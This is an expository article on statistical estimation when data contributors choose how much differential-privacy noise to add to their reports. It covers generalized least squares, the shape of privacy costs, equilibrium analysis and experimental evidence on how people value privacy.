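# Statistical estimation when users choose how much privacy noise to add

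## Noisy self-reported data and the analyst's problem

Statistical estimation usually starts from data whose errors nobody controls. An instrument has a certain accuracy, and the analyst, who collects the readings and fits a model to them, looks for the best way to combine them. But when the data come from people who can add random noise to their answers before handing them over, they choose how much to add, and their choice depends partly on what the analyst plans to do with the answers.

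A medical study might measure how the concentration of some substance in the blood changes with age. The patients' ages are public, but their test results are private, and some patients fear that an insurer will use them to raise premiums. Each patient therefore adds a random number to her result and releases only the sum. More noise hides the true result better but makes the study less accurate, and a patient may care about accuracy because the study could lead to a treatment she needs. *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013) formalizes this trade-off, and *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* (Gast, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) corrects and extends the model.

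The harm one patient's noise does to the study depends on the analyst's estimator. If the estimator gives noisy reports very little weight, a patient who adds more noise barely harms the study and has little reason to hold back. The same extra noise does more harm if the estimator weights every report equally. So the analyst cannot try several estimators on one set of noisy reports and keep the most accurate, because the same patients would have submitted different reports under each estimator.

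### The linear model and precision

Call each person or organisation that holds a private value a user. User i has public features xᵢ, such as age and weight, and a private value yᵢ. The model says that

yᵢ = βxᵢ + eᵢ,

where β is the unknown quantity the analyst wants and eᵢ is inherent noise, with mean zero and variance σ². Inherent noise is there before anyone hides anything: two patients of the same age have different blood. With several features, β and xᵢ are lists of numbers and βxᵢ is the sum of their products. The model is less restrictive than it looks, since the analyst can enter the square of age, or age times weight, as a further feature.

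The user reports ỹᵢ = yᵢ + zᵢ, where zᵢ is random noise with mean zero and a variance sᵢ² that she chooses. The two kinds of noise are independent, so the report has total variance σ² + sᵢ². Its precision is one divided by that:

λᵢ = 1/(σ² + sᵢ²).

Suppose σ² is 1. A patient who adds no noise reports at precision 1, the highest possible, while one who adds noise of variance 8 reports at precision 1/9. Precision 0 means infinite noise, which is equivalent to not taking part in the study. The noise does not have to be Gaussian.

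The analyst also learns each report's variance. Gast and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a hospital database. The patient chooses the precision at which to grant access, the database adds the noise, and the researcher receives the noisy value along with its true precision. In a survey, a respondent might give an interval instead of a number, and its width would indicate the precision. The assumption is much harder to defend when users add the noise themselves and can misstate how much they added.

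### Weighting reports by their precision

The simplest case is estimating a mean, where every user has the single feature xᵢ = 1 and β is the population average. Generalized least squares (GLS) weights each report by its share of the total precision, λᵢ/Σλ, and the resulting estimate has variance 1/Σλ. Ordinary least squares (OLS) ignores differences in precision and takes the plain average of the reports.

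With the two patients above, whose reports have variances 1 and 9, the precisions are 1 and 1/9 and add up to 10/9. GLS gives the first report a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the resulting estimate has variance 0.9. The plain average has variance (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the first report alone. Under GLS, including a noisy report never raises the variance, because the report's weight shrinks as its noise grows.

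For the general case, stack the features into a matrix X with one row per user, put the precisions on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, and write ỹ for the column of reports. Then

β̂ = (XᵀΛX)⁻¹XᵀΛỹ, with covariance matrix (XᵀΛX)⁻¹.

The covariance matrix contains the variance of each estimated coefficient and the covariance between each pair. Setting every feature to 1 recovers the weights λᵢ/Σλ, and replacing Λ with the identity matrix gives OLS.

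How informative a report is also depends on the patient's features. Suppose the line passes through zero and there is one feature, so that the GLS variance is 1/Σλᵢxᵢ². If the feature value is 1 for the precise patient and 3 for the noisy patient, each contributes 1 to the sum and the variance is 0.5. The two reports are equally informative about the slope because the noisy patient's larger feature value makes up for the noise. OLS would give a variance of 0.82.

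The formula also shows when estimation is impossible. If every patient who reports anything useful is fifty years old, the analyst cannot separate the effect of age from the overall level, however precise the reports are, because the matrix XᵀΛX has no inverse. Ioannidis and Loiseau use the term "blind spot" for a direction that the analyst cannot estimate, and they set the estimation cost there to infinity.

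### The premise of the Aitken theorem

A linear unbiased estimator is a weighted sum of the reports that is correct on average. By the Gauss-Markov theorem, ordinary least squares (OLS) has the lowest variance of any such estimator when all reports have the same variance. Alexander Aitken extended the result in 1935 to reports with unequal variances, for which generalized least squares (GLS) has the lowest variance. With several coefficients, "lowest" means that no other linear unbiased estimator has a smaller variance for any coefficient or any weighted combination of them. Estimators outside this class can be more accurate, for instance by accepting some bias.

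To prove this, we can write any linear unbiased estimator as GLS plus an adjustment to the weights, which must cancel out over the features to keep the estimate unbiased. The GLS estimate and the adjustment term are uncorrelated, so the adjustment can only add variance. For a mean, the added variance is the sum of each squared adjustment times the variance of that report. The plain average of the two patients' reports moves the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), an adjustment of 0.4 down and 0.4 up. This adds 0.16 × 1 + 0.16 × 9 = 1.6 to the variance, raising it from 0.9 to 2.5.

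The theorem compares estimators while holding Λ, and therefore the precision of each report, fixed. That is the right comparison for instruments, but it may not be for patients, who can choose how much noise to add in response to the estimator. Suppose the second patient considers cutting the total variance of her report from 9 to 5. The variance of the estimate would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 under the plain average, but only from 0.9 to about 0.83 under GLS. The reduction is fifteen times as large under the plain average, the estimator that the theorem ranks lower. If she would bring her variance below 2.6 under the plain average but leave it at 9 under GLS, the plain average would give the better estimate.

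The arithmetic does not show whether real privacy costs produce so large a response. Ioannidis and Loiseau at first concluded that GLS stays optimal when users respond, but Gast and colleagues withdrew that as a general claim after finding counterexamples among users whose privacy costs differ in shape. When precisions are fixed, the variance of GLS shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of users n grows. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* (2021) examines whether that rate still holds when users choose their own precisions.

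### Noise from users and noise from a trusted analyst

The patients in this model add noise to their results before the analyst sees them, because they do not trust the analyst. Much of the work on data privacy assumes that the analyst can be trusted. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post by Joseph Near and David Darais for the US standards institute, compares the two arrangements. In the central model, a trusted curator stores everyone's true data and adds noise only to the results it publishes. In the local model, each person adds noise before sending their data, so a thief who breaks into the server finds only noisy values. Google chose the local model for its RAPPOR system, and Apple uses it to learn which emojis are popular.

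Local noise greatly reduces accuracy. Suppose we estimate the mean of n values between 0 and 1 using noise from the Laplace distribution, a common choice in this field. If ε is the strength of the guarantee defined below, each user in the local model adds noise of variance 2/ε², which averaging reduces to 2/(nε²). In the central model, a trusted curator has to hide only one person's influence on the average, which is at most 1/n, and can do so with a single draw of variance 2/(n²ε²). For 1,000 users and ε = 1, the variance from privacy noise is 0.002 in the local model and 0.000002 in the central one. Ordinary sampling error adds a variance of at most 0.00025, so most of the error in the local model comes from privacy noise. NIST accordingly describes Apple's emoji counts as useful only for the most popular emoji.

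Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, give the formal definition. A noisy report Z satisfies local differential privacy at level ε if, for any two true values x and x′ and any set S of possible reports,

P(Z in S, given x) ≤ e^ε × P(Z in S, given x′).

Whatever the user reports would have been almost as likely if her true value had been different. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee and more noise. Duchi and colleagues also show that someone who sees the report and must decide between two equally likely true values will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This minimum is about 27% at ε = 1 and under 5% at ε = 3.

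Randomizing survey answers to protect respondents predates the definition of differential privacy. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, describe a method due to the statistician Stanley Warner, in which respondents give the correct answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question with probability 2/3 and the wrong one with probability 1/3. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 2, so ε is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the true share of "yes" is π, the expected share among the reports is 1/3 + π/3, and the analyst can solve for π. Suppose 40% of 1,000 respondents report "yes". The estimate of π is then 20%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had answered truthfully. The survey would need more than thirteen times as many respondents to match the precision of truthful answers.

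Duchi and colleagues take ε as given and look for the most accurate procedure that satisfies it. When users choose their own noise, the analyst must predict ε. For values between 0 and 1 with Laplace noise, ε corresponds to a precision of λ = 1/(σ² + 2/ε²). Recovering ε from the precision requires knowing the shape of the noise as well as its variance. For example, uniform noise over a fixed interval doesn't satisfy local differential privacy at any ε, because some reports would be possible under one true value and impossible under another.

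### Equilibrium, public goods and the order of moves

Predicting the noise requires a theory of how users choose it. In the regression model, each user bears two costs. The privacy cost c(λ) is her loss from reporting at precision λ. The estimation cost f(λ) is a single number that measures how inaccurate the analyst's estimate is, given everyone's precision; for a mean, it can be the variance. Each user picks the precision that minimizes the sum of the two costs, taking the other users' choices as given. A set of noise choices is a Nash equilibrium if no user can gain by changing only her own.

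Gast and colleagues treat the accuracy of the estimate as a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. This tempts users to free-ride by adding more noise, because other people's data already make the estimate good. Under GLS, if the other users' precisions add up to 1, a user who raises her precision from 0 to 1 cuts the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.5. If theirs add up to 9, the same change cuts the variance only from about 0.111 to 0.1, though she gives up just as much privacy.

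*Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the loss that follows. Three users estimate a mean by the plain average, with σ² = 1 and Laplace noise, and each has a privacy cost equal to her ε. A user's own noise adds 2/(9ε²) to the variance, so she minimises 2/(9ε²) + ε and chooses ε³ = 4/9, or ε ≈ 0.76. The added variance makes the estimate worse for all three users, but she ignores the harm to the other two. A planner minimising total cost would count that variance three times and choose ε³ = 4/3, or ε ≈ 1.10. The estimate has variance 1.48 in equilibrium and 0.88 under the planner (the paper prints 0.89).

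In their equilibrium analysis, Gast and colleagues make the strong assumption that users know one another's costs, which is more plausible for a few hospitals pooling records than for thousands of patients.

The order of events also matters. The analyst first announces an estimator, users then choose their noise knowing how their reports will be used, and finally the analyst receives the reports and computes the estimate. By then the precisions are fixed, so the premise of the Aitken theorem holds again and GLS is the best linear unbiased estimator, whatever the analyst announced. An analyst who had promised the plain average would therefore be tempted to switch to GLS. Users who foresee the switch will choose their noise as they would for GLS, so announcing a different estimator changes their behaviour only if the analyst cannot switch later.

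## What precise data cost the user

How strongly a user reacts to an announced estimator depends on the slope of her privacy cost c(λ), meaning the extra privacy she gives up by adding slightly less noise. Most versions of the game assume that c is increasing and convex, so more precision always means a greater loss of privacy, and each further unit adds at least as much loss as the one before.

Ioannidis and Loiseau call both assumptions "standard and natural", but they justify only the first, on the grounds that less noise means less privacy. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* defends the second, convexity, with examples about the cost of producing data. If a report is the average of several measurements, its precision is proportional to their number, so the cost is linear. If it comes from a computer simulation, higher precision may need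 a polynomial increase in computing time, so the cost rises faster than linearly. Neither example applies to a patient who already has her test result and worries about her insurer.

### The first small disclosure

The cost of reporting at precision λ is often written as c(λ) = rλᵖ, where r sets the overall size of the cost and p is the cost exponent. The slope is rpλᵖ⁻¹. As λ approaches zero, the slope falls to zero if p is above 1, stays at r if p equals 1, and grows without limit if p is below 1. If reporting at precision 1 costs a patient 100 euros, reporting at precision 0.1 costs her 1 euro when p = 2, 10 euros when p = 1, and about 32 euros when p = 1/2.

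When p is above 1, a very noisy report has almost no privacy cost, so any user who cares about the estimate will send one. Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, in *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects*, assume that both the cost and its slope are zero at λ = 0, and prove that when all users have the same cost, nobody withholds data completely. When p is very large, the cost resembles a step function, negligible up to some precision and prohibitive beyond it. When p is below 1, the first small increase in precision adds the most cost, so a user tends either to withhold her data or to report it with considerable precision.

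### From ε to precision

Much of the literature on differential privacy states the cost in terms of ε, so we need to convert it. Laplace noise has variance 2Δ²/ε², where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible values. Leaving inherent noise aside, this gives

λ = ε²/(2Δ²), or ε = Δ√(2λ).

Precision λ is proportional to ε², so doubling ε quadruples the precision. A cost proportional to εᵐ is therefore proportional to λ^(m/2), which makes the cost exponent p equal to m/2. If the cost is linear in ε, p is 1/2 and the cost is concave in precision. The cost is convex in precision only if m is at least 2.

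Papers in this literature usually assume that the user's cost is linear in ε. Bassily and colleagues do so, and trace the assumption to a 2011 paper by Ghosh and Roth on buying private data at auction. A bound in *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2022) shows why it is plausible. Let q be the lowest probability of some bad outcome, such as a refusal of insurance, that a user could achieve by making her data look as harmless as possible. Under ε-differential privacy, her actual data can raise that probability to at most e^ε × q. If q is 1%, the bound is 1.1% at ε = 0.1, 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. For small ε, the increase is roughly εq, so it is linear in ε. The bound rises faster at larger ε, but it is still concave in precision for all ε below 1.

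Inherent noise with variance σ² limits a report's precision to 1/σ², and ε must go to infinity as precision approaches that maximum. A cost linear in ε is then concave in precision below a quarter of the maximum and convex above it. At a quarter of the maximum, the added noise has three times the variance of the inherent noise. For values between 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1/4, so the cost is concave at least up to ε ≈ 1.6.

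We can also measure harm by what an observer learns. Suppose an insurer already knows β and predicts the patient's result from her age, with an average squared error of σ². The best linear correction based on her noisy report reduces that error by σ⁴λ. If her privacy cost is proportional to this reduction, it is linear in precision, so p = 1. With σ² = 1, a truthful report removes all of the insurer's squared error, and a report at precision 1/9 removes a ninth of it.

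So the first measure of harm gives p = 1/2 for small disclosures and the second gives p = 1. To get p above 1, we have to assume something more, for instance that the insurer ignores information too vague to act on.

### Equilibrium when the cost is not convex

The shape of the cost matters for prediction because Ioannidis and Loiseau use strict convexity to prove that the game has only one equilibrium with a finite estimation cost. Their proof relies on a potential function, the estimation cost plus the sum of everyone's privacy costs. When one user changes her noise, this function changes by exactly as much as her own total cost does. If the function is strictly convex, it has a single minimum, which is the equilibrium.

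When privacy costs are concave, the potential function still has a minimum. No user can reduce her own cost there, because doing so would also reduce the function. An equilibrium therefore exists, but there may be several.

Suppose an analyst uses GLS to estimate the mean of two users' data. There is no inherent noise, the estimation cost is the variance, 1/(λ₁ + λ₂), and a user who reports at precision λ has privacy cost √λ. If the second user withholds her data, the first minimises √λ + 1/λ and chooses λ ≈ 1.59. The second user then gets an estimate with variance 0.63 without disclosing anything. Reporting at precision 0.1 would give her a privacy cost of 0.32 and reduce the variance by only 0.04. At every other positive precision, the privacy cost also exceeds the reduction in variance, so she continues to withhold her data. The same holds with the users swapped, so there are at least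 two equilibria, and the model does not determine which occurs.

Linear costs are a borderline case. If both users have privacy cost λ, each wants the total precision to be 1 and doesn't care who supplies it. Precisions of 0.5 and 0.5 form an equilibrium, and so do 0.9 and 0.1. The model therefore predicts the accuracy of the estimate but not how much noise each user adds.

The plain average avoids this difficulty. As in the three-user example from Bassily and colleagues, a user's noise adds the same amount to the variance whatever the others do, so she has exactly one best choice even though her cost is linear in ε. She also cannot stay in the average and leave its accuracy entirely to others, because infinite noise in one report would make the average useless to everyone.

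### How people react to noise and risk

The assumption that users are worse off when their data are more exposed has good support. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) found in *I need a better description* that people were more willing to share private information when leaks were less likely. Telling participants in the same study that a system used differential privacy, however, did not make them more willing to share, whichever of six descriptions they read, as Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models*.

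Few people know what the privacy guarantee means. *I need a better description* concludes that the descriptions in common use set expectations haphazardly and can mislead. In earlier experiments, reported in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), online workers said which answers they would share with a health app, and they struggled to see how random noise protected them. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, designed explanations of ε itself for people deciding whether to contribute data. In a talk on the results, Nanayakkara (2023) reported that explaining ε improved people's understanding of the risk and that people were sensitive to changes in it. A cost function that depends on ε may therefore describe well-informed users fairly well, but it describes most people today poorly.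 Apple, for example, collects some health-related usage data at ε = 2 per day, and Dekel and colleagues think most users of such systems don't know how much protection they get.

Xiong and colleagues let people choose the noise themselves, a decision close to the one in the regression game. They recruited 295 American online workers, explained one form of differential privacy to each, and showed them maps of parking locations with low, moderate and high noise. Participants then picked a noise level for four uses of their own parking data. They chose high noise in 40% of commercial cases, such as advertising, and in 29% of cases that served the public, such as planning disabled parking. Across all uses, the three levels were almost equally popular.

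These figures come from the 217 participants who remained after the researchers removed 73 people who always ticked the first answer and others who failed too many comprehension questions. Before that filtering, fewer than half had correctly answered one of the two questions about how noise affects privacy and accuracy. The choices were also hypothetical. Participants who wanted high noise for advertising said both that they disliked advertisements and that companies already had too much data, so we cannot tell whether a commercial use raises the privacy cost or lowers the value of an accurate estimate.

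Differences between users are easier to establish. Of the 53 people who gave usable explanations, four chose high noise for every purpose, and one of them argued that vehicle location is always sensitive. Participants preferred noise much more strongly in an earlier experiment that Xiong and colleagues describe. In that experiment, 228 people tried three levels of randomization on sensitive questions, then chose one for a final, highly sensitive question, and three quarters chose the most noise. Xiong and colleagues criticise the study for explaining how noise protects privacy but neglecting its effect on accuracy. People who see no drawback to noise will choose the maximum under any increasing cost function, so we can't infer the function's curvature from this result.

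The best evidence on curvature comes from a laboratory experiment by Dekel and colleagues. They seated 328 people in groups of eight and asked each person to split $10 between themselves and a group account that benefited everyone. At the end, each participant stood up while an experimenter read out either their contribution or a random whole number from 0 to 10. Over seven rounds, the researchers varied how likely the experimenter was to read out the real contribution, and each probability corresponds to a value of ε.

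| Probability of a true announcement | ε | Average share contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30.9% |
| 5% | 0.46 | 32.1% |
| 25% | 1.54 | 37.0% |
| 50% | 2.49 | 36.8% |
| 75% | 3.53 | 41.3% |
| 95% | 5.35 | 44.5% |
| 100% | ∞ | 46.9% |

Participants gave more as their contributions became more visible, presumably to avoid looking selfish. Across the finite values of ε, a 1% increase in e^ε raised contributions by about 0.07%. The effect was similar in the first round alone, when nobody knew that other privacy levels would follow. Participants had practised with a virtual roulette wheel and die, and they answered 85% of the comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt.

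The averages also lie within about two percentage points of a straight line when plotted against the probability of a true announcement. When that probability is low and the listener corrects for the randomization, an announcement's precision is proportional to the square of the probability. A reaction proportional to the probability is therefore proportional to the square root of precision, which matches a cost exponent of 1/2. This is suggestive at most, because the experiment measured how much people gave away to look good, which is only indirectly related to how much privacy they would give up for a better estimate. The results are also least certain near zero, where the exponent matters most. Between the two strongest privacy levels, the estimated elasticity is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.17, so a first small disclosure might have had no effect.

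The experiment also casts doubt on the regression model's assumption that noise hides a user's value without changing it, because the privacy level changed participants' contributions. In a medical study, a test result is hard to alter, but answers about drinking or exercise could also change with the privacy level.

*Privacy Elasticity* (2026), a newer paper by the same team, Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, compares the effects of privacy and money on contributions. Contributions fell by about 0.23% for each 1% increase in the price of giving, so a 3–4% change in privacy was needed to match a 1% change in price. The paper also discusses an objection from a group of social scientists led by Joseph Hotz, who argue that people may care about absolute risk, whereas ε limits only relative risk. At ε = 0.5, the chance of a bad outcome can rise by up to 65%. A patient might ignore that increase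 if the chance starts at one in a million but care a great deal if it starts at 10%. Her cost would then depend on the baseline risk as well as on her noise, and two studies with the same ε could need very different values of r.

### Stated and actual valuations

Estimating r from a survey is risky because what people say about privacy differs from what they do. In research that Chessa and colleagues review, people place a high value on their data in hypothetical scenarios but hand over real data for free services or small discounts. One survey they cite found that only about 25% of people would accept money for personal information. In some surveys on health research, a majority were entirely uncomfortable with researchers using their data without giving notice and asking for consent. These answers, taken literally, predict that many users would withhold their data, but experiments with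 real transfers suggest that far fewer would.

Offering users a choice of noise may itself change the cost. *The Hidden Cost of Accommodating Crowdfunder Privacy Preferences* (2014) describes a randomized field experiment on a crowdfunding site that let contributors hide information about their donations. A treatment that made contributors less sensitive to privacy raised the probability of a contribution by about 4.9%, and the study concludes that offering ways to hide information can raise concerns and deter people. Chessa and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite effect, in which the mere presence of privacy controls reassured people and led them to disclose riskier information. These experiments give reason to doubt the regression game's assumption that c is the same whether or not anyone asks the user about noise.

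### When other people's data reveal yours

The models also assume that a user's privacy cost depends only on her own precision. This assumption fails when her value is correlated with someone else's. Suppose a patient and her sister have test results with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and an insurer knows the average result. If the sister reports her exact result, the insurer can predict the patient's result with a remaining variance of 0.36. By this measure, the patient has lost 64% of her privacy before she reports anything, and adding noise to her own report cannot restore it.

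Her own report now reveals less new information. If she adds noise of variance 1 and her sister stays silent, the report cuts the insurer's variance from 1 to 0.5. After her sister's truthful report, the same noisy report cuts it only from 0.36 to about 0.26, so her additional loss is about 0.10 instead of 0.50. She is worse off than before, but she has less reason to hide, so she may well add less noise, which works against the temptation to free-ride.

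*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2022) and *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) study platforms that buy users' data. In both, the platform can pay a user little because other people's data already reveal much about her. She ignores the harm that her own data do to others, and the platform may collect more than is good for users as a group.

In the regression game, correlation makes each user's cost c(λᵢ) depend on everyone's precision, and the game may no longer have a potential function. Without one, the proof of a unique equilibrium fails even if every cost is convex. Bassily and colleagues also let each user's cost rise or fall with the number of participants.

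Some exposure remains even when the users' inherent noise is independent, because the analyst publishes an estimate of β. Anyone who knows a patient's age can use that estimate to predict her result, whether or not she took part. This is not a loss under differential privacy, which, as Dekel and colleagues point out, limits what a report reveals about one person's data but not what it reveals about the world. If the study finds that patients of her age tend to have high readings, an insurer can raise her premium without seeing her report. The privacy cost c(λ) excludes that harm, and the estimation cost f(λ) counts the more accurate estimate only as a benefit to her.

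## Predicting how much noise users will add

With a privacy cost for each user in hand, the analyst can work out how much noise to expect. In the regression game, user i picks a precision λᵢ between 0 and 1/σ² to minimise

cᵢ(λᵢ) + f(λ₁, …, λₙ).

For a regression with several coefficients, the estimation cost f has to reduce a covariance matrix to one number. The usual choice is the trace, which is the sum of the coefficients' variances. Another is the average squared error of the estimate's predictions. Both double when the covariance matrix doubles, so their error exponent q is 1. A third option, the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, quadruples, so its q is 2.

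All users share the same f, but they can still differ in how much they care about accuracy. A user who cares twice as much as everyone else behaves exactly like a user with half the privacy cost, so the analyst can put such differences into cᵢ. Differences in what users want to know are harder to handle. If one patient cares only about the effect of age and another only about the average result, they have no common f, and the method below does not apply.

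### The balance each user strikes

A user stops adding precision when a little more would cost her as much in privacy as it would save in estimation error:

cᵢ′(λᵢ) = −∂f/∂λᵢ.

The left side is her marginal privacy cost, and the right side is how much the estimation cost falls per unit of precision she adds. When the users estimate a mean and f is the variance, the right side is 1/(Σλ)². In a regression with the trace as f, it is xᵢᵀA⁻²xᵢ, where A = XᵀΛX is the information matrix. The condition becomes an inequality at the limits of her precision. She withholds her data if the left side is already larger at zero precision, and she reports her true value if the right side is still larger at 1/σ².

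Suppose three patients are 30, 40 and 50 years old, and the analyst fits a straight line to their results. Measure age in decades from 40, so that x is −1, 0 and 1. Let σ² be 1, let each patient's privacy cost be λ², and let f be the variance of the intercept plus the variance of the slope. If the youngest and oldest patients report at precision a and the middle one at precision b, the intercept has variance 1/(2a + b) and the slope has variance 1/(2a). The conditions are

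2b = 1/(2a + b)² and 2a = 1/(2a + b)² + 1/(2a)².

They give a ≈ 0.60 and b ≈ 0.24. The 40-year-old's report contains no information about the slope, so she has less reason to be precise. She adds noise of variance 3.1, and the other two add noise of variance 0.7.

### One function for the whole game

With many users it is easier to minimise a single function than to solve all these conditions together. That function is the potential,

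Φ(λ₁, …, λₙ) = f(λ₁, …, λₙ) + Σcⱼ(λⱼ).

When one user changes her precision, the other users' privacy costs stay the same, so Φ changes by exactly as much as her own total cost. In an equilibrium, therefore, no change to a single precision can lower Φ. If the costs are smooth and convex and f is finite, changing several precisions at once cannot lower Φ either, because if it did, changing at least one user's precision alone would also lower Φ. So every equilibrium with finite estimation cost minimises Φ. Φ includes the estimation cost only once, although all n users bear it, so the equilibrium is less accurate than a planner would like.

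A minimum exists because Φ goes to infinity as the information matrix approaches a singular matrix. The privacy costs determine whether that minimum is unique. *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* states that the finite-cost equilibrium is unique for all convex costs, but its proof wrongly assumes that f is strictly convex in the precisions. For a mean, f depends only on the total precision, so two users with linear costs can have many equilibria.

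In *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources*, Roussillon, Gast and colleagues give a narrower result. The equilibrium is unique if every privacy cost is strictly convex, and otherwise all equilibria have the same estimation cost. To see why, suppose two equilibria had different information matrices. Halfway between them, the estimation cost would be strictly below the average of the two, and the privacy costs would be no higher than their average. Φ would then be below its minimum, which is impossible.

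The potential also helps explain how users might reach the equilibrium without calculating it. When two users with privacy cost λ² estimate a mean, they each choose 0.5 at equilibrium. Suppose the second user starts at 0.1. The first user's best response is 0.73, the second then responds with 0.40, and the next moves are 0.55, 0.47 and 0.51. Φ falls with every move, from 1.75 after the first move to 1.50 at the equilibrium. Gast and colleagues conclude that users who start with finite noise will converge to the equilibrium if each keeps choosing her best response.

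That argument works when users move one at a time. If ten users with cost λ² revise their choices at once, they overshoot. Starting from 0.160 each, slightly below the equilibrium of 0.171, they move to 0.189, then 0.147, then 0.212. Users' choices could swing this way in a study that repeats every year if everyone reacts to last year's accuracy. The swings die out if each user moves only halfway towards her best choice.

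### Equilibria with infinite error

The game can also have equilibria in which the estimation cost is infinite. Suppose all three patients withhold their data. One report cannot determine both the intercept and the slope of a line, so a patient who reported alone would give up privacy and still get no estimate. No patient gains by changing only her own choice, so universal withholding is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of any set of precisions that leaves the data unable to determine every parameter, if no single user can fix this by changing her own precision.

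Estimating a mean is different, because one report is enough to make the variance finite. Chessa and colleagues note that in this case universal withholding is not an equilibrium even if the penalty for having no estimate is finite, as long as that penalty outweighs the privacy a user loses by reporting.

Gast and colleagues call the infinite-error equilibria trivial and suggest two ways to exclude them. The analyst can limit the variance of the noise, so that every report has some precision. Or the study can include a few people who report their data regardless of what others do, one for each coefficient, with features different enough that their reports suffice to estimate every coefficient. For the straight line, two volunteers of different ages would be enough. But "trivial" understates the problem, because a patient may well refuse to be the first to join a study that cannot succeed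 without several others. A few committed volunteers would change her decision.

### Identical users

When n users with the same privacy cost λᵖ estimate a mean and f is the variance, the solution has a simple formula. Everyone chooses the same precision, so the total is nλ and the condition becomes pλᵖ⁻¹ = 1/(nλ)². Hence

λ* = (1/(pn²))^(1/(p+1)),

or 1/σ² if that is smaller. With p = 2 and n = 10, each user reports at precision (1/200)^(1/3) ≈ 0.171, and the estimate has variance 1/1.71 ≈ 0.585. Each report has a total variance of 5.85, so if σ² is 1, the added noise accounts for 4.85 of it. If σ² were above 5.85, nobody would add any noise, since their results would already be noisier than they wanted.

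With 100 users, each user reports at a precision of only 0.037, but the variance of the estimate still falls to 0.271. Chessa and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of strictly convex costs, neither each user's precision nor the variance of the estimate ever rises as the number of users grows.

An error in the assumed size of the privacy cost causes a smaller proportional error in the predicted precision. If the cost is rλᵖ, then r multiplies p in the formula, so with p = 2 the precision is proportional to r^(−1/3). If the analyst assumes r = 1 and the true value is 2, precision will be 0.136 instead of 0.171, and the variance will be 0.737 instead of 0.585. This is somewhat reassuring because surveys and experiments disagree so much about how people value privacy.

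Changing the error exponent can raise or lower the precision users choose. If users care about the square of the variance (q = 2), ten users choose a precision of 0.178, slightly more than before, and a hundred choose 0.032, slightly less. This is because squaring makes users care more about reducing a variance above 0.5 and less about reducing one below it.

### The ratio of privacy cost to estimation cost

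Even without the formula, there is a simple relation between the two costs at equilibrium. Suppose every privacy cost has the form rᵢλᵖ, with the same exponent but possibly different sizes, and multiply all the precisions by a common factor t. The potential becomes tᵖΣcᵢ + t⁻ᑫf. At an equilibrium with no user at the maximum precision, t = 1 must be the best factor, so the derivative there is zero and

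pΣcᵢ = qf.

The identity holds in the example with ten users, where the privacy costs add up to 10 × 0.171² = 0.292, half of 0.585. It also holds for the three patients and the straight line. An analyst who knows p and q can therefore infer the users' combined privacy cost from the accuracy of the estimate, without knowing any rᵢ. For a mean with q = 1, the first-order condition gives a version for each user, in which p times her privacy cost equals f times the weight of her report in GLS.

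The identity fails when some users have reached the maximum precision, because they cannot scale their precision up. Then pΣcᵢ can be smaller than qf, though not larger. If the exponents differ between users, Gast and colleagues show that the total privacy cost lies between qf divided by the largest exponent and qf divided by the smallest. Their proof does not account for the maximum precision, so the lower bound also requires every user's equilibrium precision to be below that maximum.

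### Users with different privacy costs

When the users estimate a mean, the right side of the first-order condition is the same for everyone, so all users who are not at a limit have the same marginal privacy cost. With costs rᵢλᵖ, it follows that

λᵢ/λⱼ = (rⱼ/rᵢ)^(1/(p−1)).

For p = 2, a user with four times another's privacy cost reports with a quarter of the precision. If two users with r = 1 and r = 4 estimate a mean together, they choose precisions of 0.68 and 0.17. The user with r = 1 would have chosen 0.50 if her partner also had r = 1, so she makes up for part of the other's caution. The variance of the estimate is 1.17, compared with 1.00 for two users with r = 1.

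The differences become extreme as p approaches 1. At p = 1.1, a user whose privacy cost is twice another's reports with about a thousandth of the precision. At p = 1, where costs are linear, only the users with the lowest cost per unit of precision contribute anything. For everyone else, the estimate is already accurate enough that improving it isn't worth the loss of privacy.

This conclusion assumes that the user with the lowest privacy cost can be as precise as she likes, but inherent noise may prevent that. Suppose σ² is 1 and three users have privacy costs 0.25λ, 0.5λ and 1.5λ. The first would like a total precision of 2 but can supply only 1, so she reports her true value. The second then contributes a precision of 0.41, and the third withholds her data.

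### The link to experimental design

Linear costs also determine which feature values the data come from. In the theory of optimal experimental design, an analyst spreads a fixed amount of precision over the possible feature values to minimise f. Roussillon and colleagues prove that with linear costs, users spread their precision in the same proportions at equilibrium, although nobody coordinates them. This happens because the sum of the privacy costs then depends only on the total precision supplied by the users with the lowest cost per unit of precision. For any given total, the potential is therefore lowest when the spread minimises f, as in the design problem.

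The effect appears when the three patients have a privacy cost of λ instead of λ². An experimenter fitting the line would put half the precision at age 30, half at age 50 and none at 40. At equilibrium, the 30- and 50-year-olds each report at precision 0.71, and the 40-year-old free-rides on them by withholding her data entirely, even though the intercept is the average result at her age.

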